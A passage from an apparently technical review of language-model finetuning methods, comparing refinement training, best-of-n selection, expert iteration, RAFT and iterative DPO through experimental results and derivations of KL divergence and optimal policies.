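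| Summary written by an annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

About half of the improvement over an even 50% came from just telling the model to write something better. The criticism added 4.5 points and the selection another 5.2.

The model was also worse at selecting refinements than a rule that simply takes the longest one. On a separate set of 200 posts, the model's choice beat a randomly chosen refinement 56% of the time, while the longest refinement did so 65% of the time. The embedding method from 2022 did no better than chance, probably because 31 annotators express themselves in more varied ways than a few researchers. Stiennon and colleagues had corrected for a similar length bias on the same kind of posts. Scheurer and colleagues report no such correction, so their win rates may partly reflect a preference for longer summaries.

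### Win rates after finetuning

The main evaluation compared each model's summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by the annotators. This was a harder standard than the one used in 2022, since judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. With 5,000 training examples, GPT-3 won 31.3% of comparisons when finetuned on refinements, 28.9% when finetuned on the annotators' summaries and 27.3% when finetuned on the initial, uncorrected summaries. The FeedME model that had written the initial summaries won 22.5%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points and counts ties as half a win.

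Scheurer and colleagues conclude that refinements are better training targets than human summaries, but the evidence for a difference is thin. The 2.4-point gap is not much larger than the standard error of either figure, and it shrank to 0.6 in a second evaluation of the same summaries. Even equal results would be notable, because people clearly thought the human summaries were better texts. The refinements probably did as well because they were easier for GPT-3 to learn. Before finetuning, its average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, and after finetuning it fitted new refinements much better than new human summaries. A model can evidently learn as much from a good answer in a familiar style as from a better answer in an unfamiliar one, which counts in favour of any method that trains on model-written text.

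However, the model trained on refinements moved further from the original GPT-3 than the model trained on human summaries, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Its KL divergence from GPT-3 was 1.10 nats, compared with 0.55 for the other model. They measured this on text generated without a post to summarise, so the values are not comparable with the distances Stiennon and colleagues calculated for best-of-n summaries.

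The headline result, summaries on a par with human ones, needed one more ingredient. From the annotators' 5,000 comparisons, the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each test post. They tested this combination in the second evaluation, where the judges ranked a different set of systems:

| System | Win rate against human summaries |
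|---|---|
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements, best-of-64 | 50.8% |
| FeedME, best-of-64 | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 finetuned to write a criticism and then a refinement | 26.1% |

The figure for refinements alone was 31.3% in the main evaluation and 36.0% in this one, so 50.8% should be compared with 36.0%. Best-of-64 selection accounts for the whole gain of nearly 15 points. Replacing FeedME with the finetuned model added about 6 points, which shows that the model had learned something from the criticisms that selection by the reward model did not supply.

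Both evaluations omit two simpler methods: finetuning GPT-3 on the summary that annotators preferred in each comparison, and finetuning it on the reward model's best-of-64 choices. The first would have shown what criticism adds to a plain choice between two summaries, which takes a third of the annotation time. The second is rejection-sampling finetuning, which the 2020 work had not tried.

### Two and three rounds

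All these results come from a single round. In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues describe a smaller experiment with up to three rounds of 100 refinements each. They first finetuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements of FeedME summaries. The finetuned model then summarised another 100 posts, people criticised those summaries, and the researchers continued training the model on the resulting refinements. They repeated this for the third round.

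The first control was the round-one model, trained further on 100 more first-round refinements, which corrected FeedME's summaries of the same posts. The two-round model and this control were trained on equal amounts of data and differed only in which model's summaries people had criticised. The two-round model won 53.2% of the time, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the result is less than two standard errors from 50%.

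Continued training may also be a poor way to use first-round data. Developers who had 200 first-round refinements from the start would normally train on them all at once. The researchers therefore finetuned the original GPT-3 on 200 and on 300 first-round refinements as new controls, and compared these with the models that had gone through several rounds. They also finetuned the original GPT-3 on the pooled refinements from all rounds.

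| Model trained on several rounds' data | Control | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, continued training | Continued training on 200 first-round refinements | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, continued training | Trained from scratch on 200 first-round refinements | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, continued training | Trained from scratch on 300 first-round refinements | 50.9% |
| Two rounds' data, retrained from scratch | Trained from scratch on 200 first-round refinements | 48.9% |
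| Three rounds' data, retrained from scratch | Trained from scratch on 300 first-round refinements | 55.6% |

Against the stronger controls, continuing to finetune the same model from round to round had no measurable benefit. Retraining on the data from all three rounds did help, with a result almost three standard errors above a draw. The comparison in the last row is also the cleanest test of repetition, because both models started from the same weights and learned from 300 refinements with the same loss. They differed only in whether people had kept criticising the original FeedME summaries or had moved on to summaries from the newer models.

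Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the continued model suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples erases what a network learned from earlier ones. On this account, later rounds produced better data, but the model lost some of its earlier learning as it trained on that data. Retraining on the whole pool avoids the problem, as does STaR's method of returning to the original model each round. The researchers concede that forgetting does not explain why retraining on two rounds' data failed to help.

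The model that the second round started from may partly explain that failure. In the main evaluation, GPT-3 finetuned on 100 refinements won only 19.6% of comparisons with human summaries. That was no better than GPT-3 finetuned on 100 uncorrected summaries, and below FeedME's 22.5%. People in the second round were therefore criticising summaries from a slightly weaker model than in the first, so there was little reason to expect better refinements.

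The hyperparameters differed as well. The researchers used those for 100 examples whenever they continued training, but tuned them anew for the controls with 200 and 300 examples. They acknowledge that this and the size of the dataset could have affected the outcome. The method needed more than 100 examples to beat its own baseline, so 100 a round is very little. The continued models wrote the summaries that people criticised in rounds two and three, and the researchers retrained GPT-3 only afterwards, on the accumulated data. They planned a further experiment in which the model retrained on two rounds' data would write the summaries for the third.

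## The mathematics of one round and of several

The small experiment with three rounds of corrected summaries could not establish what repetition adds, because data were scarce and training was imperfect. If we assume instead that a model has unlimited data and fits any target distribution exactly, we can calculate what one round of each method does and what a second round adds. Any larger gain from repetition in real training must come from something this ideal case leaves out.

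The calculations all use one example. For some prompt, a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. The rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2.

### The best-of-n distribution

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the model scores no higher than $y$. This is the cumulative distribution function of the reward, and in the example it equals 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The winner of n independent samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all n samples do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all n score strictly below $y$ leaves the probability that $y$ itself wins:

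$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F^-(y)$ is the probability that a random answer scores strictly lower than $y$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for a model with finitely many answers and no tied scores. In the example, best-of-2 gives A probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$, B probability $0.81 - 0.36 = 0.45$, and C the remaining 0.19.

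For most prompts a language model has so many possible answers that each is very improbable. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the answers as continuous, which turns the difference above into a product:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y)$$

The KL divergence from the original model is then the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log F(y)$ over the winners. Among winners, $F(y)$ has the same distribution as the largest of $n$ uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Stiennon and colleagues used this formula for the distances they listed for their best-of-n policies.

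Researchers long treated this formula as exact for any model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when individual answers have appreciable probability, because some of the n samples are then duplicates. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers with equal probability. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence stays below $\log 2$ (0.69 nats). In the example with A, B and C, the true divergence for best-of-2 is 0.12 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so the formula is accurate when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long free-form answers but usually not for one-word answers.

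In the continuous case, the best-of-n winner beats a single sample from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 89% for n = 8 and 98% for n = 64. Gui and colleagues show that no policy at the same KL divergence has a win rate more than one percentage point higher. Both results assume that the same judge selects the winner and scores the comparison.

### Composing rounds of selection

A model that imitates the winners perfectly has the best-of-n distribution, so its cumulative distribution function is $F^n$. Selecting the best of m samples from this model raises that function to the power m, which gives $F^{nm}$. Two rounds are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-nm from the original model, and k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$. In the example, a second round of best-of-2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, the same as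 one round of best-of-4.

Two rounds of best-of-8 are thus equivalent to best-of-64. They move the policy about 3.2 nats in KL divergence from where it started, compared with 1.2 for one round, and each further round adds about $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats. The two rounds use 16 samples per prompt instead of the 64 needed to get the same result in one round.

The saving in samples grows quickly enough to change how the 2020 overoptimisation curves should be read. In that work, even 2,048 samples kept the policy well below the roughly 10 nats at which true quality typically starts to fall. Six perfectly imitated rounds of best-of-8 reach 11.5 nats with 48 samples per prompt. The large n needed to move that far limits a single round of selection, but repeated rounds avoid this limit.

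Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used this identity in *BOND*, a method that trains a model to match a best-of-n distribution, and tested it on news summaries. With a fixed target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest target. When they aimed instead at best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a model that they updated every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. The repeated and single-target runs lay on essentially the same curve of reward against KL divergence. The repeated runs went further along that curve but did not get more reward for each nat.

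As the number of rounds $k$ grows, $F^{n^k}$ shrinks towards zero for every answer except the highest-scoring one, so that answer ends up with all the probability. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses this limit as the equilibrium of a game in which each of two policies maximises its win rate against the other. It also shows that mixing in the original model at every round, in suitable proportions, leads to a less extreme limit that balances win rate against KL divergence from the original model.

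### Fixed pass/fail filters

Many versions of expert iteration keep every answer that passes a fixed test, without ranking them. If a share $p$ of the answers passes, perfect imitation removes the failures and multiplies the probability of every other answer by $1/p$. All of the new model's answers pass, so the next round discards nothing and leaves the model unchanged. In the example, a filter that requires a reward of at least 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 after the first round and every later one. C remains a third as likely as B, although C has the higher reward.

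ReST raises its threshold as training goes on, so later rounds do remove some answers. But the ideal endpoint still depends only on the last threshold, because filtering at a low threshold and then a high one leaves the same answers as filtering at the high one alone. The intermediate rounds only reduce the amount of sampling needed. If one answer in ten clears the first threshold and one in ten of those clears the second, each round keeps a tenth of its samples, whereas a single round at the second threshold would keep only one in 100.

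With a fixed filter, any real gain from a second round must have another source. One is imperfect fitting. A finetuned model still fails some of the prompts it was trained on, and the next round of filtering can remove those failures. The other is solving prompts that the model could not solve before. Suppose the right answer to a hard problem has a probability of 0.1%. With 96 samples, the number Havrilla and colleagues drew, the chance of finding it is 9%. If training on easier problems raises the probability to 1%, the chance in the next round is 62%. A calculation for a single prompt cannot capture this generalisation from one prompt to another.

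Results from theorem proving fit this account. *OptProver* (2026) reports that expert iteration on formal proofs raised the model's success rate sharply in the first round, both for single attempts and for the best of 32, and by less in each later round. It attributes the slowdown to the hard problems that remained.

### DPO's target

DPO starts from a different goal, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

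$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the solution, define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential in the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

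This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round the difficulty by solving for the reward instead. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its reference probability, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on reward differences, so the term in $Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. This leaves

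$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho^*(y_w)}{\rho^*(y_l)}\right)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and their comparisons cover all the answers, $\pi^*$ minimises this loss. In the example with $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e$ and $e^2$, then divides by 2.15, which gives 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34 for C.

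### Refreshing the reference or keeping it

Iterative DPO can use the previous round's model as its new reference. In the ideal case, each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{kr(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the example, the second round gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as one round with $\beta = 0.5$. The second round needs no new data, because its result is proportional to $\pi_1^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and both policies are already known. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a token-by-token version of this relation to estimate the policy under a stronger or weaker penalty without retraining.

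If the developers keep the original reference, the ideal endpoint $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is the same in every round. New rounds change only which answers the judges compare. This can still help a real model, because the new pairs show where the current policy goes wrong.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared refreshing the reference each round with keeping it fixed, using a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. With a penalty of 0.1, refreshing the reference gave scores of 83.9 and 51.2 on two benchmarks, compared with 79.9 and 48.0 for a fixed one. The gain may not come from the moving reference itself, because the penalty was the same in every round, which in effect put the refreshed run's target further from the starting model. A fairer control would have kept the reference fixed and divided the penalty by the number of rounds.

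In theory, one round with a small $\beta$ can reach the same policy as several rounds with a larger $\beta$, but the single round must learn a much larger change from a fixed set of preference pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that lowering $\beta$ generally improved two 7-billion-parameter models until $\beta$ became too small.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that every ideal refreshed round that changes the policy brings it closer, in KL divergence, to the policy that maximises the reward alone. In the example, the reward-maximising policy always answers C, and the KL divergence falls from 2.3 nats to 1.1 and then to 0.4. If the reward is a flawed model of what people want, the policy still moves steadily towards whatever that reward scores highest.

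### Ranks and reward gaps

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best-of-2, one round | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-2, two rounds | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| DPO, one round | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| DPO, two rounds, fixed reference | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| DPO, two rounds, refreshed reference | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.06 |

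Two rounds of selection and one round of DPO give C the same probability but leave very different amounts of A, because selection depends only on the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, the best-of-2 rows would not change, while one round of DPO would give C 99.9% of the probability. If the rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, DPO would barely change the policy, while one round of best-of-2 would still cut A from 0.6 to 0.36. Selection is therefore unaffected when a reward model exaggerates one gap, but it treats a trivial difference like a large one.

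Sessa and colleagues show that, in the continuous case, best-of-n is the optimum of the same penalised objective as DPO, with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. This reward falls steeply among the worst answers and is nearly flat among the best, so selection works mainly by avoiding bad answers. This explains the low probability of A after two rounds. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the reward's shape and its insensitivity to scale make it harder to exploit than ordinary rewards.

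Under extra assumptions, best-of-n and exponential reweighting produce nearly the same policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for very long answers in a simplified model of language. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, for large n, best-of-n approximately matches an exponential reweighting with $\beta$ near $s/\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $s$ is the spread of the rewards. Since k rounds of selection replace n with $n^k$, they lower the effective $\beta$ by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, while k rounds of refreshed DPO lower it by a factor of k.

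The two methods therefore drift at different rates. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, k refreshed rounds of DPO move the policy $k^2s^2/2\beta^2$ nats, so the distance grows with the square of the number of rounds, while for repeated selection it grows roughly in proportion to that number. With $\beta = s$, DPO has moved 0.5 nats after one round and best-of-8 has moved 1.2, but DPO has moved further by the fourth round, and after the sixth it has moved 18 nats, compared with 11.5 for best-of-8. Real rewards won't stay normal that far into the tail, so the pattern of growth is more reliable than the exact figures. This pattern suggests that a penalty that works well for one round of DPO can be too weak for several.

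### Filtered finetuning as reinforcement learning

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) draws on older results from robotics and control to show how finetuning on kept answers is connected to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's current answers, while finetuning on kept answers trains the model to imitate answers that an earlier model gave.

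Let the reward R be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of the new policy can be written as an average over the old model's samples, each weighted by how much likelier the new policy is to give it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number u, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

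$$J(\pi) \ge p + p\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where p is the old model's pass rate and $D^+$ is the set of answers that passed. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $\log\pi(y)$ over the kept answers, which is the SFT objective. Filtered finetuning therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

The floor equals the true pass rate only while the new policy gives the kept answers the same probabilities as the old one, and the gap widens as training proceeds. If a quarter of the old model's answers pass, perfect imitation of the kept answers raises the true pass rate to 1 but the floor only to 0.60. The next round samples from the new model, so the probability ratios return to one and the floor again equals the true pass rate. Qin and Springenberg interpret ReST and its relatives as repeatedly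 maximising this floor. A round that raises the floor therefore cannot lower the average pass rate on the training prompts. This guarantee covers only what the filter checks, and it assumes enough samples to estimate the averages.

Developers can also tighten the bound without new samples, by giving more weight to kept answers that the current model already finds likely. The weights become erratic as the model moves away from the data. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested one such scheme on 10,000 medical examples with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%, but rose to 42.0% with a KL penalty.

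A plain filter also has a different optimum from DPO. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, point out that the KL penalty is meant to leave some probability on low-scoring answers that are plausible under the reference, whereas a filter removes them. They prove that, with unlimited data, supervised finetuning reaches DPO's optimum without a contrastive loss if it keeps every sample from the reference and weights each by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. In the example, the weights are 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C, and finetuning with them gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

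### Answers that never appear in the data

These calculations all assume that the data contain every answer in the right proportions. C has a probability of 0.1, so eight samples miss it 43% of the time. Coverage is the extent to which the samples include the answers that the target policy should give. Shu and colleagues calculate exactly how much poor coverage lowers the penalised objective. If S is the set of answers in the data, the best policy that uses only S falls short of the optimum by $\beta\log(1/\pi^*(S))$. In the example, the answers other than C have 66% of the target policy's probability, so missing C gives a loss of 0.42.

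More passes over the same data cannot recover this loss. A rare correct answer is likely to appear only after on the order of $1/p$ samples, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of producing it. Resampling from an improved model helps if that chance is small but not zero. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero through every round of either method. Neural networks never assign exactly zero, but an answer that appears once in a billion samples is out of reach in practice. In single training runs with Qwen models, Shu and colleagues found that performance levelled off when they trained on one fixed set of samples, and that refreshing the samples gave better results.

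If answer C is missing from the dataset, perfect imitation drives its probability to zero, whereas DPO on pairs of A and B fixes only the ratio between their probabilities and leaves C's probability unconstrained. A policy that gave C 90% and split the rest between A and B in the ratio 42 to 58 would reach the same minimum DPO loss as the true optimum. This does no harm if C is excellent, but the data contain no information about the quality of unseen answers.

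DPO has another problem when each pair has only one label, as most do. The loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling as the gap z between winner and loser grows, so no finite gap minimises it, whatever $\beta$ is. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but the loss has no separate KL term, so in practice early stopping and a low learning rate have to help keep the model close to the reference model.

Limited data may also explain why two methods with the same ideal optimum differ in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2026) finds the most support for an explanation that applies when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Training directly on the comparisons searches a much larger set of policies.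 Expert iteration with a learned reward model also learns the reward first and then uses it to train the policy, so the argument plausibly extends to it.

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compares finetuning on good outputs with best-of-n, which uses a learned reward model to select among outputs at the time of use. The comparison uses the simplified task of generating strings of bits. If the model can represent the correct solution, finetuning learns faster than best-of-n as answers get longer. If it can't, the better method depends on how the model falls short.

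### What the losing answers contribute

The best-of-n distribution exactly minimises the loss for supervised finetuning on winning samples, but with finite data the model approaches that distribution slowly. Gui and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for both dialogue and summarisation, and finetuned the model on the best answers. The finetuned model was only marginally better than the original.

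The discarded answers contain usable information, because theory predicts how far apart the best and worst should end up. Under best-of-n, the log-ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst answer's should rise by an average of $(n-1)(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1})$, or about 18 nats for n = 8. Gui and colleagues trained the model towards this gap with a variant of the loss in IPO, a relative of DPO that targets a set gap instead of widening it indefinitely. Training this way used the data much more efficiently than SFT. But a loss that contains only the gap can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the worst answer's probability drops further. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

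Their final method, BoNBoN, adds the two losses. The SFT term keeps the winner's probability high, and the contrastive term supplies information about the loser. The best-of-n policy minimises both terms, so they don't conflict. BoNBoN came closer to true best-of-8 than either loss alone. Ordinary DPO and IPO could match its win rate only with much more drift, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length. All the experiments treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the true judge, so they exclude errors of judgement by construction.

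Sessa and colleagues arrive at a similar mixture from the two directions of KL divergence. SFT on winners minimises the divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model, which penalises the model heavily for missing any good answer but only lightly for keeping bad ones. The reverse divergence penalises bad answers that the model still gives, and estimating it requires sampling from the model and scoring every sample, including the losers. On news summaries with n = 8, SFT alone earned less reward, while an equal mixture of the two earned about as much as the reverse divergence alone and stayed close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses only the reverse direction and also reports high rewards with little drift.

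Filtered finetuning gains one mathematical advantage by leaving out rejected answers. Its objective has an upper bound, because the log-probability of a kept answer cannot exceed zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) identifies this bound as the reason that STaR, ReST and ReST-EM are stable. The log-probability of a rejected answer has no lower limit, so a method that pushes it down without a safeguard can keep increasing its objective while the model's performance collapses.

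## Head-to-head results when the judge can be trusted

The mathematics suggests that rejected answers help when data are limited, and that further rounds help when the first leaves errors behind. Experiments test both ideas most clearly when the judge is seldom wrong. For maths problems, researchers use an answer key. For dialogue, they sometimes use a "gold" reward model both to label the training pairs and to grade the finished models, which makes its judgments correct by definition. Elsewhere they rely on people, or on GPT-4 after checking its judgments against people's. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now long outdated, so their scores are useful only for comparing the methods.

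### One round, with and without the losing answers

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. They started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after SFT on human-written summaries, and used the comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained separate copies with DPO, with PPO against a reward model, and with SFT on the preferred summary from each comparison. GPT-4 then judged each model's summaries against the reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, while SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n's.

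DPO and SFT on preferred summaries started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons, so this is a fair test of the loss function. But imitation had little to gain, because each preferred summary was the better of only two. If one model had written both, a perfect imitator of the winners would beat that model at most two-thirds of the time. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it can keep widening the gap between winner and loser.

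GPT-4's win rates against PPO were close to people's for DPO but not for the SFT starting model. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 67% of these pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other (65%). But people preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 32% of the time. DPO's win rate against PPO is therefore 22 points higher than the SFT model's when GPT-4 judges, but 15 points higher when people do.

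Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the judge was reliable because the same sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and graded the results. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It outperformed SFT on the preferred answers alone, and even a version of PPO that optimised the classifier's score directly.

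Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran a stronger test of the loss, because the model wrote nearly all the winners and all the losers itself. They took the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K. An answer key sorted the solutions, and the researchers formed about ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones, in case the model had found none. The training loss was a sum:

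$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution in tokens, so the added term is the SFT loss per token, and $\alpha$ was 1. As controls, they trained the same model on the same correct solutions with SFT alone, and on the same pairs with DPO alone. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which has competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one round.

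| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

DPO alone did worse than SFT on both maths datasets and better only on the science questions. With an SFT term added, it beat SFT on every dataset, although its lead on MATH is 0.9 points, little more than one standard error for 5,000 test problems. The probabilities of the training solutions help to explain these results. On GSM8K, SFT raised the probability of the incorrect solutions nearly as much as that of the correct ones, presumably because the two look alike. DPO alone widened the gap but made both less likely. Only the combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Two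 months later, Gui and colleagues also combined SFT with a preference loss in BoNBoN, for the same reason.

### Expert iteration against PPO

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO in 2023 but did not include DPO. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies by an assistant, judging helpfulness and harmlessness. They first finetuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which matched held-out human choices 75% of the time. In each round of RAFT, they then sampled up to 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model on the highest-reward reply to each prompt.

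| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Unique word pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 110,759 | 145 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 102,437 | 128 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 101,260 | 125 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 117,588 | 146 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 123,576 | 156 |

RAFT matched or exceeded PPO's reward without a KL penalty, and it worsened perplexity less. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, in this case the replies that people preferred, so lower is better. RAFT's wording was also more varied, but partly because its replies were longer. The share of word pairs that were distinct was nearly the same for RAFT with 32 samples (0.258) as for PPO with the stronger penalty (0.262).

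Human judges compared the 32-sample version of RAFT with PPO on 100 prompts. Against PPO with the stronger penalty, they preferred RAFT on 66 prompts and PPO on 14, and called the rest ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, which had earned more reward, they preferred RAFT by 44 to 32, a difference that chance could explain. With GPT-4 as the judge, RAFT won that second comparison by 69 to 28, again a wider margin than with human judges.

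RAFT with 32 samples took about 7 hours on eight GPUs, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. The comparison is uneven, however, because RAFT updated every weight while PPO used LoRA, which updates only small added matrices. PPO needed LoRA because it had to keep several models in memory.

In the same experiment, real imitation fell well short of the ideal. Before any RAFT training, the best of 32 replies from the SFT model had an average reward of 3.43. One round of perfect imitation would have reached that level, but RAFT stopped improving after 10 to 12 rounds, at 2.29. In the ideal calculation, each round multiplies the effective n, but the actual gains were far smaller. One likely reason is that each round trained the model on only 2,048 prompts, while the test used new ones.

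### Another round or more data

Pang and colleagues trained with their combined loss for four rounds. In each round, they sampled from the newest model and also used it as the reference policy. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. To test whether the second round had helped only by supplying more pairs, they also trained the original model for one round on twice as many pairs. That model reached 74.8%, a gain of 1.7 points from doubling the data, compared with 4.9 points from a second round.

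The control is good but not perfect. The researchers doubled the data by forming more pairs per problem, which does not add new solutions, whereas a second round adds 30 per problem. Updating the reference model also moves the ideal target further from the starting model, as halving the penalty $\beta$ would. This probably does not explain the gain, because the researchers tried half their chosen $\beta$ when tuning the first round and preferred the larger value.

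They ran SFT for only one round, which gave 65.2%, while the headline 81.6% in their abstract comes from four rounds, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the loss function. Doubling the data raised SFT only to 66.9%, but a second round of sampling might have raised it more.

Contrastive training also ran short of data as the model improved. The model made fewer mistakes on the science questions, so the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. Expert iteration gets no training data from problems that the model always fails. Iterative DPO gets none from problems that the model always solves, and it can use the ones the model always fails only if someone supplies a correct answer.

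Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, held the number of labels fixed instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA and used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model for both labelling and grading. Ordinary DPO used 77,000 pairs sampled in advance. The three-round version started with 25,000 of these and used the remaining 52,000 labels on new pairs, each with one answer from the newest model and one from a reference model. Each round used all the pairs collected so far.

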